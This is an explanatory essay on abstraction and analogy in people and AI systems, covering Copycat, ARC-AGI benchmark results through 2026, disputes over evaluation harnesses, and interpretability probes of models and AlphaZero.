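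A robot vacuum cleaner in a room of five by five squares can be in 25 positions. Its charger is in the middle of the top row. The two halves of the room are mirror images, so the robot can record its row and its distance from the middle column and ignore which side it is on. That leaves 15 states. The robot must also match up its actions, since moving left on one side is equivalent to moving right on the other. If it only needs to reach the charger, it can record just the number of steps to get there, from 0 to 6, which leaves 7 states.

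Such a grouping loses nothing if any two states *s* and *t* in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action *a*:

R(*s*, *a*) = R(*t*, *a*) and P(*z* | *s*, *a*) = P(*z* | *t*, *a*) for every group *z*

Here R is the expected reward, and P is the probability that the action takes the robot into group *z*. A puddle on the left side of the room would make the mirror grouping invalid. If the robot also had to water a plant in one corner, it would need to know more than the number of steps to the charger. Whether a grouping is good therefore depends on its purpose.

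Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, measured what happens when the grouping is too fine or too coarse. They trained networks to sort pictures of clothes into ten types and gradually made the networks' internal categories coarser. Then they gave the networks a new task, sorting the pictures into tops, shoes and everything else, with one labelled example of each. Accuracy rose to about 70% as the categories merged, then fell as the networks began to group pictures that belonged apart. Across their experiments, the right level of detail mattered when there were few labelled examples, but with plenty of examples any sufficiently detailed network did about equally well.

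Useful grouping doesn't require much of a mind. A thermostat divides all the possible conditions of a house into "too cold" and "warm enough", which is sufficient to control the heating, but it can't use the distinction for anything else.

### Analogy

An analogy carries a pattern of relations from one situation to another that looks different on the surface. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) set out to explain which parts of the pattern people carry over. Her example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system, with the nucleus corresponding to the sun and the electron to a planet.

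Gentner separates attributes, which describe one thing ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it. In her theory, people drop the attributes and try to keep the relations, favouring those that belong to a connected system.

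This preference for systems explains why people who hear the analogy between the solar system and the atom conclude that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, but not that it is hotter. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and the two facts have the same form. But mass belongs to a system in which force, distance and motion constrain each other. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it, whereas a cooler sun would not change the orbits. The gravitational force is G·*m*·*m*′/R², where *m* and *m*′ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The electric force in the atom has the same form, with charges in place of masses.

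A good mapping can still mislead: electrons do not really follow orbits as planets do.

Gentner places analogy and abstraction on the same scale. "The atom is a central force system" conveys the same relations as "the atom is like the solar system", but it involves no concrete details to ignore, such as the sun's yellow colour. As the objects in an analogy become more like variables, the analogy becomes a general law.

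Structure mapping has worked best when people have prepared the input. Mitchell's 2021 review describes a system built around a program version of Gentner's theory. It solved 56 of 60 problems in a standard intelligence test made of visual patterns, but people had already divided the pictures into objects for it. Mitchell objects that real situations do not come divided up. When Joe Biden called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders, listeners understood at once. But a program might store the Golden Gate as a relation between three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two, and then it could not match them. In her view, deciding how to describe a situation is part of making the analogy, and the theory leaves out that step.

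### Concept formation

Forming a concept means making a new idea that can be used as a unit in later thinking. It has to last, unlike an analogy, which may be used once and forgotten. A merchant without the concept of inflation can notice that bread, cloth and candles cost more than they did last year. With the concept, he can also ask what causes inflation, compare it between countries and write it into a contract.

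Mitchell reviews a system by Lake and colleagues that learned a library of pen strokes from 30 alphabets. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it built a small program that could recognise the character and draw new versions of it. Each program is a new concept in a modest sense, though the designers had decided in advance that concepts would be characters made of strokes.

Reuse is a reasonable test of whether a concept is worth having. In *Abstraction Learning*, Deng, Ren and Chen (2018) built a network for recognising handwritten digits that kept its general units separate from those for particular tasks. As it learned more tasks, it relied more on its existing units and made fewer new ones.

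### The letter puzzles

In the early 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised a set of puzzles that isolate what makes an analogy good. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Almost everyone says ijl, because they see the change as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". Other rules also fit the change from abc to abd. "Replace the rightmost letter with d" gives ijd, and "replace every c with d" leaves ijk unchanged.

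Applying the same change literally to iijjkk gives iijjkl, but most people answer iijjll because they see three pairs and change the last one. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, Mitchell (2001) calls this a conceptual slippage from "letter" to "group of letters".

The puzzle with xyz is harder, because z has no successor. Most people answer xya, treating the alphabet as a circle, but the alphabet in Hofstadter's puzzles is not circular. Others suggest xyd, xyy or just xy. Many people find wyz the most satisfying answer, even if they did not think of it. Since abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz at the end, they are mirror images, with a corresponding to z and c to x. "Rightmost" slips to "leftmost" and "successor" to "predecessor", and the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor".

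Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote a program, Copycat, to model how people find such answers. It has a network of about 60 concepts, and many small processes that build and break up descriptions of the strings, partly at random. Each concept has a fixed "conceptual depth", which *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) describes as roughly how far the concept is from anything directly visible. For example, "opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than "a". Once Copycat notices a deep concept, the concept stays active longer and affects more of what follows. When "opposite" becomes active, slippages between all pairs of opposites become easier.

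This suggests why wyz seems deep. It needs several slippages, but they all follow from the single idea of swapping things for their opposites. This resembles compression, since one short idea accounts for several changes. By contrast, xyd comes from changing the rule only where it failed, without considering anything else about the two strings.

Copycat's behaviour fits this account. Mitchell ran it 1,000 times on a puzzle in which the string to change is mrrjjj. It answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. The second answer depends on noticing that the groups have lengths 1, 2 and 3, so the last should grow to 4. The program keeps a "temperature", which is lower when its description of the strings is more coherent. The average final temperature was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj, so the rarer answer was better by the program's measure.

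Hofstadter (1984), in an earlier report also called *The Copycat Project*, argued that "no single fixed rule will suffice" to settle which answer is right, and supported this with a series of awkward strings. A rule about the last letter fails on pairs, a rule about pairs fails on strings that run backwards, and neither helps with aababc, which some people split into a, ab and abc and extend to aababcd. Choosing the most abstract answer does not work either. Someone could treat ijk as a mirror image of abc and answer hjk, but nothing in the strings prompts the reversal, so the answer looks bizarre.

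Copycat has the same problem, because its designers chose the depth of each concept by hand, from experience of what tends to matter. Hofstadter expected that different values would produce different cognitive styles. Popularity cannot decide which answer is best either, since it would favour xya. Researchers have given such puzzles to language models. Marking a system by the most common human answer measures how humanlike it is, which may differ from how well it abstracts.

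### A ladder of four abilities

The four notions and the puzzles suggest a ladder of abilities, each usually harder to achieve than the one before:

1. **Recognising a pattern.** A system notices that abc is a run of successive letters, or that a string repeats 01.
2. **Applying it to a new surface.** It makes the matching change to ijk or iijjkk, which look different but are still strings of letters.
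3. **Transferring it to another domain.** It uses what it knows about planets to reason about atoms.
4. **Inventing a concept nobody has supplied.** It makes a new unit of thought, and later problems become easier because of it.

Copycat manages the first two and moves slightly towards the third when it shifts from the order of letters to the length of groups. It doesn't reach the fourth, because it starts every run with the same concepts and keeps nothing from the previous one. The program based on Gentner's theory shows that a program can manage one rung without another. It can map the solar system onto the atom, but somebody else must first recognise the patterns in each and write them down.

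A new surface and another domain differ in degree. Invention is the hardest to verify, particularly in a system trained on a large share of everything people have written, because a concept that seems new may be in a book the testers have not read.

### Whether all capable learners find the same abstractions

If abstractions depend on purposes, a machine with different purposes might have quite different ones. John Wentworth, who works on making AI safe, has argued that they would mostly be the same. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the physical world. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but almost everything about them that affects the other side of the room comes down to a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. The other details get lost in noise on the way. In symbols, there is a short summary f such that

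P(far | near) ≈ P(far | f(near))

so that someone who knows the summary gains almost nothing from the full details. Any learner that needs to predict things at a distance then has a reason to find f, whatever its particular goals. The argument is more convincing for air than for "justice" or "a good joke", where it is much less clear what the summary would be or who would need it.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea about neural networks, the Platonic representation hypothesis. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and similar items get similar lists. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network has learned only from text and another only from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating pictures, words and brain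 activity as projections of one underlying world. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites supporting work in which networks with different designs and training arrived at similar representations, which also helped to predict brain activity.

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each pair, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the caption's ten nearest according to a language model, then counted the overlap. Stronger language models had more overlap with the vision models.

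*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures. For one pair of models, the average overlap was 13.5% with 1,024 pictures and 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car, but in a large one, the vision model picks a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Two vision models, or two language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing description does not simply explain the gap. But when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection, the agreement between vision and language held steady. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

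How similarity is measured affects whether models appear to converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the similarity scores for chance. Koepke and colleagues report that this removed most of the evidence for global convergence but left the agreement between neighbourhoods, which they also consider coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that what two models share depends on the similarity criterion, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria they reliably meet.

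The opposing view is older than neural networks. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in 1934 that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists of differences in heat, and a bat's of echoes. The psychologist James Gibson held that perception depends on what an animal can do, so a branch is a perch to a sparrow and an obstacle to a cow. Hofstadter made a similar point about culture, arguing that no two languages place the same concepts close together, which is why literal translations often miss the meaning.

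Colour words are a well-studied case. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay found in 1969 that some languages had only two basic colour terms and others eleven, but that speakers of different languages largely agreed on the best examples of the colours they named. Other researchers have disputed how universal this pattern is. The pattern resembles the result for vision and language models, where the most prominent features match but the boundaries differ.

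There is fairly good evidence of broad agreement but only weak evidence of agreement in detail. Networks may agree broadly because the world's structure leads every learner to the same categories, or because the networks picked up the categories from people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. A fairer test would use a learner trained without human examples, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

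## Do today's systems abstract or match surface patterns?

A system that solves a puzzle may have found the rule behind it, or it may have relied on something that tends to go with the right answer, such as a familiar run of letters. Its score is the same either way. The two explanations lead to different predictions about how it will do when the surface of the puzzle changes but the rule stays the same.

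If the system abstracts, the changed details should hardly affect its score. If it matches surface patterns, its score should fall, and fall further the less the new version resembles its training data. A system can also do some of both. People make more mistakes with unfamiliar material too, so the system's drop in score should be compared with theirs.

### Letter puzzles in a different alphabet

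Early tests of this kind used letter puzzles like those that Copycat solves. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did as well as people on them. But when other researchers varied the puzzles in ways that made no difference to people, the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 fell, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025).

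Lewis and Mitchell altered the alphabet. Suppose l and t trade places, so that t now comes after k. If abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijt. A system that has the idea of a successor can apply it to the new order, while one that relies on the ordinary alphabet will still answer ijl.

But a system may give a wrong answer either because it lacks the idea of a successor or because it has the idea and loses its place in the unfamiliar alphabet, much as someone who understands long division can still get a sum wrong. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also came before reasoning models, which can write out the new alphabet and check each step against it.

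### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers can separate these causes better if they ask for the rule as well as the answer. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) offers puzzles suited to this. They use the format of Chollet's ARC-AGI grid puzzles but are simpler and grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". People did far better on them than the programs of the time. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 also did far worse than people, and that the version given the grids as pictures did worse than the one given them as text.

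By 2025 the gap in scores had closed, at least for text. Beger and colleagues gave the 480 ConceptARC tasks to three reasoning models and asked each for a grid and a rule in words. They then judged whether each rule used the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit them.

| Solver | Right grids from text | Right answers that rest on an unintended or wrong rule (text) | Right grids from pictures | Intended rules from pictures |
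|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | about 7% (from pictures) | 73.0% | not comparable |

In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fit all the examples, but the numbers only encoded the colours as text, so changing the colours could change which objects the rule removed.

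Most of o3's right answers rested on the intended rule, so surface matching does not explain most of its score. But the share that rested on something else was about four times the human share. That comparison is rough, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. People also saw pictures while the models received numbers, and nobody has checked whether people given numbers would take similar shortcuts.

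When the tasks are shown as pictures, the scores instead understate the models' ability to abstract. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the tasks but drew the right grid for only 29%, partly because the models had trouble identifying the size of the grids. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but more than 90% of the grids the researchers checked followed the stated rule.

### The same rule in a new notation and a new use

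Later models still depend on surface patterns to some extent. The same team took the ARC-AGI puzzles, which models usually receive as grids of digits, and replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. This kept the rules the same and removed no information, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the first set of puzzles and from 23% to 15% on the harder second set.

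A system that ignored the notation would have lost no accuracy, while one that had only memorised digit patterns would probably have lost almost all of it. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in their usual notation. But models also have far more practice with digits in general, and this test cannot separate the two causes.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) kept the notation but changed what the solver had to do with the rule. Someone who has grasped a rule can usually apply it in more than one way, so the researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, five tasks for each puzzle. The models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids followed it, make up a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. On 400 published puzzles, the share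 on which each model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

These figures look worse than they are. Someone who succeeds nine times in ten at each of five independent tests passes all five only 59% of the time. No group of ordinary people took the five tests, either. The designers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual way, which doesn't show how people would do on the other tests.

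Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then made a mistake in one of the other tests. On the published puzzles, its mistaken answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so most of the mistakes did not come from following the rule it had written. However, each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again without seeing its program. A person would have remembered it. The result shows that a model can find a rule once and miss it the next time, which is a different weakness from understanding a rule and ignoring it.

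Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test of consistency in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 ConceptARC-style puzzles, each with three examples of one rule and ten new grids to solve. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight language models they tested, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%.

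A solver that got every grid right when it knew the rule, and every grid wrong when it didn't, would get all ten right on 63% of the puzzles. If each answer independently had a 63% chance of being right, the figure would be about 1%. Qwen falls between the two. Slips in applying a known rule explain part of the shortfall, since a solver that is 95% accurate once it knows the rule still gets all ten right only 60% of the time. Partial rules that work on some grids and fail on others probably explain much of the rest. Unfair puzzles are a less likely cause, because for 69% of the puzzles, at least one model in the study solved each of the ten grids.

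Qwen did well on puzzles about position, scoring 83% on those about the centre of a grid. It did poorly at comparing and counting, scoring 40% on puzzles about order, 36% on same and different, and 33% on counting. Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models so that others could reproduce their results. Neither they nor Beger and colleagues tested the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best evidence on those models comes from the latest part of the ARC-AGI series.

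### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet released the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. It has 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and he kept 200 private. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, number and space, so that reading and schooling give no advantage. In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85%, and the best entry reached about 54%. Soon afterwards an early version of o3 scored 76% on a separate hidden set, and 88% with more time to reason.

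ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them, but the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24%. The contest limits how much computing an entry can use, and scores rose faster with fewer limits. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles in December 2025, using GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting in a harness Poetiq built. GPT-5.2 alone, at a medium setting, was the model that scored about 23% in the test with symbols and digits.

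The third set, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier sets as tests of passive intelligence and the new one as a test of adapting on the fly. A player sees a simple two-dimensional scene and a few possible actions, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then apply this to later levels, which may add something new. There are 135 games, and at least two people with no special training have solved each one. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

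### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

A program that tries enough moves will eventually finish many simple games without understanding them. One such program won a preview of ARC-AGI-3. Its author, Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, told Scarfe in a podcast interview that it searched by brute force, skipping only actions that left the picture unchanged. Its performance collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency.

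The score for a level compares the number of actions that the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

score = (*h* / *a*)², or 1 if that is smaller

If the human baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions by the AI | (*h* / *a*)² | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 12 | 0.69 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

Because the ratio is squared, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the points. The cap keeps a very good performance on one level from making up for a poor one on another.

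Quite different performances can produce the same very low score. If all levels counted equally, an AI that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as the human baseline would score 1%. An AI that played one level in a hundred perfectly and finished none of the others would also score 1%. A score of 100% requires better play than the human average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game records that the average human tester scored 48%. A player who finished every level would get that score by taking about 44% more actions than the baseline.

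### From under 1% to 100% in 2026

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the games came out in March. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games played by these two models. Staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had AI tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

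The most common error was noticing an effect without fitting it into any theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth action that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint. But it never combined these into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to copy the target picture.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout. They inferred how to play from a slight resemblance on the screen and wasted actions testing those theories. This is almost exactly the surface matching that the hypothesis describes.

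A model could finish a level and still draw the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. That mistake didn't prevent a win on the first level, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept clicking on targets to fill them.

ARC Prize described the difference between the two models as one of compression. Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a short but wrong theory and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 mentioned the right idea more often but didn't settle on any theory. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

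The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, beating the previous record of 7.8%. Opus 5 solved five games that no AI had solved before. It also translated some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do.

OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had held the record, published its objection to the test on July 29. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When the record of a game grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

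This does not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, because the 38.3% comes from the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on those games even in the standard harness, with 13.3% against 7.8% in the official test. But OpenAI's explanation casts doubt on part of the earlier error analysis. GPT-5.5 may have kept returning to Tetris and Pong partly because it did not have access to its earlier reasons for rejecting them.

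The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply. He rejected harnesses that were built for the benchmark or include knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for a standard harness and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between requests.

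Under this arrangement, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newer scores that ARC Prize published on December 4.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

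The contest results came out on the same day. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, and three other teams passed the 85% mark that no entry had reached before. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind.

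### The model or the whole system

The same model, Astra, received two scores in September that were 37 points apart. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference to how much of its own thinking Astra could keep. According to Live Science, critics of the higher score object that rival developers have no access to OpenAI's adapter. That is a good reason not to rank companies by such scores, but it does not settle whether Astra abstracts.

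Chollet's distinction is more useful. If a harness contains hints about the games, the people who wrote the hints did part of the abstraction. If it only stores the model's earlier reasoning, the model still has to find the rules of each game itself. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but that would not show that they couldn't form concepts.

The scores at different reasoning settings fit this reading. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at its maximum. With the adapter, it scored more than 98% at both. Longer thinking presumably helped in the standard harness because Astra, without its earlier reasoning, had to work out much of the game again at each move. With the adapter, the medium setting already left little room for improvement.

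Astra's result in the standard harness fits less well, because a model may write notes there and keep them for the whole game. If Astra had reduced a game to a few rules, they should have fitted into its notes. Perhaps it had the rules but wrote poor notes, since OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning still available. Or its success may have depended partly on half-finished plans and rejected guesses that never became rules. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% suggests that notes can hold most of what a model needs, at least if the model takes good notes.

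Other harnesses contribute more. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best paper prize with a method that gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search the record with code. The model writes the code, but running the code finds some of the patterns, so it is more accurate to credit the abstraction to the whole system. A business that hands work to AI also uses the whole system, so the higher scores are often more relevant to questions about control, provided the same harness is available outside the test.

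### Training for the format

High scores could also come from practice with this type of test. *PotARCin*, by Beger and colleagues, notes that developers have trained at least two models, o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on published ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that other leading models have probably had similar exposure. Such training teaches a model what sort of rule to expect, though it does not reveal the answers to hidden puzzles.

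Practice of this kind can produce high scores without much general ability. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 18 million weights, tiny by current standards, only on their own puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the new grids right. With 24 examples it got 77%, more than any of the language models, though those had seen only three. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That score would have won the 2025 contest by more than 11 points if the leaderboard's puzzles were as hard as the ones that decided the contest.

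Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain this way. Practice on similar games would teach a model to test each key early and to expect new mechanics on later levels, but it would not supply the rules of a game it had never seen. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game's state and plan moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and Live Science reports an average of 51.7% fewer per level. A player matching the scene to remembered games, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did, would waste many more moves.

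A short set of rules that covers many situations, including some that have not come up yet, counts as abstraction here. Part of the evidence that Astra formed such rules is its own written account, which may differ from what drives its choices. But its efficient play supports the account, since good moves in a hidden game must have some basis.

Astra's skill may still be narrower than its score suggests. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has simple scenes, fixed rules and no randomness, and a system can become very good at finding rules of that sort. Transferring the skill to another domain is a more advanced ability. To test for it, researchers would need private puzzles in a format that developers had no reason to practise. Commercial games offer a little evidence. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after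 the model's training data ends. However, the game is a sequel, and people had already written a great deal about the original.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model while it works on a puzzle. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. If the model relied only on how the grids look, puzzles that look alike should have similar numbers, but if it also abstracted, so should puzzles that look different and have the same kind of solution.

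Mondorf and colleagues recorded these numbers in Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read the third example, when it had enough information to infer the rule. They then compared each puzzle with two others, one that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one that required a different one. They counted how often the puzzle's numbers were closer to those of the puzzle with the same operation. Chance would give 50%.

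The model's activations mainly reflected the layout of the grids in the early layers and the operation in later ones. The puzzle with the same operation was closer 62% of the time at the first layer and 73% at the peak, which came about halfway to two-thirds of the way through the model.

 When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked much alike, the peak was still 72%, whereas a measure based on looks alone gave 60%.

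So the model does represent something more general than the look of the grids, but it is closer to "recolour" or "remove" than to the concepts people used to organise the puzzles. Grouping by those concepts, such as "inside and outside", reached only 64.5% at the same layer. Similarly, in the 2025 ConceptARC study, people's rules were more often about objects and shapes, while the models' rules were more often about cells, rows and values. Networks may form real abstractions that differ from the ones people would choose.

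The figures are also well short of 100%, and they are only correlations. A model could represent the operation clearly and still produce its answer in some other way. To test whether it uses that representation, researchers would have to shift the model's internal numbers for one puzzle towards those for a puzzle with a different operation, and see whether its answer changed to match.

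## What it would mean to surpass humans in abstraction

A machine can form real abstractions and still be worse at abstraction than people are, or better in one way and worse in another. It could surpass people in at least four ways: needing fewer examples or actions to find an idea, abstracting in more subjects, handling more levels of abstraction at once, or inventing concepts that humans lack. The difficulty also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. A typical adult is much easier to surpass than the best expert, and science as a whole is harder to surpass than either.

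### Four senses of "surpass"

A typical adult is the natural comparison for learning from few examples, since nearly everyone can pick up a new card game in a few rounds. To show that a machine is better, researchers would give it and some people the same unfamiliar task and information, and find that the machine needed fewer examples or moves. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in this way. Its human baseline for each game is fairly high, set by the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. GPT-6 Astra reached that baseline on nearly all levels when its harness preserved its reasoning.

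But the count leaves out everything the player learned before the game started. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens. Developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion, at least 100,000 times as many. People learn far more efficiently, even allowing for what evolution built into the child's brain. Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles need far less data, but they can solve only that kind of puzzle. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one that took about four hours on one chip to train and solve about 76% of the public puzzles in the first set, but it solved only 17% of those in the second.

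Whether a model surpasses humans in the number of subjects it can handle depends almost entirely on which humans it is compared with. No single person is an expert in number theory, contract law and protein chemistry, so leading models already cover more subjects than anyone alive. Matching the best expert in every subject is much harder, and demonstrating it would require strong results across a long list of subjects, with no weak ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind recent proofs doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

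Breadth can also improve abstraction itself. Someone who knows only one of two fields can't see the structure they share. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs, and for most pairs few people, if any, know both fields well. A machine that knows all hundred can look for shared structure in every pair.

Levels of abstraction are harder to count. An idea is on a higher level than the ideas it is built from. Multiplication is repeated addition, powers are repeated multiplication, and mathematicians can continue the pattern. The next operation turns 2 and 3 into 2^(2^2), which is 16, and the one after that turns them into 65,536. Working on one level at a time doesn't require keeping much in mind, but changing something at the bottom and following the effect to the top is harder. For example, if the numbers go round a 12-hour clock, so that 8 + 5 is 1, the 65,536 becomes 4.

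The right comparison for a machine is the best human expert, because experts learn to treat whole lower levels as familiar units. Researchers could add levels of abstraction to a problem while keeping its length the same, and look for a depth at which experts fail and the machine does not. Handling a longer problem is little evidence of skill at abstraction, since something long can have only one level, as a phone book does.

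To surpass humans at inventing concepts, a machine would have to outdo science as a whole. If anyone already has the concept, the machine has at most rediscovered it. The concept must also be useful, since anyone can invent a trivial one, such as a word for "a Tuesday on which it rains in Lisbon". The evidence would be a new concept that makes later problems easier to solve, including problems the machine was not working on when it invented the concept. This is the highest of the four abilities, and the one people usually have in mind when they wonder whether machines could think beyond us.

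### New concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess without human games, so any ideas it has that chess players lack must be its own. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside the network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

They began with AlphaZero's choices. Before it moves, the program explores many continuations and prefers one. For every position along the way, the network computes a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, that separates the continuations it chose from the ones it rejected:

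*v* · *z*(chosen) > *v* · *z*(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A candidate concept is a *v* that does this with as few non-zero entries as possible, so that it picks out one consideration rather than everything the network knows. Positions that score very high on *v* are good examples of the concept, even if nobody can put the concept into words.

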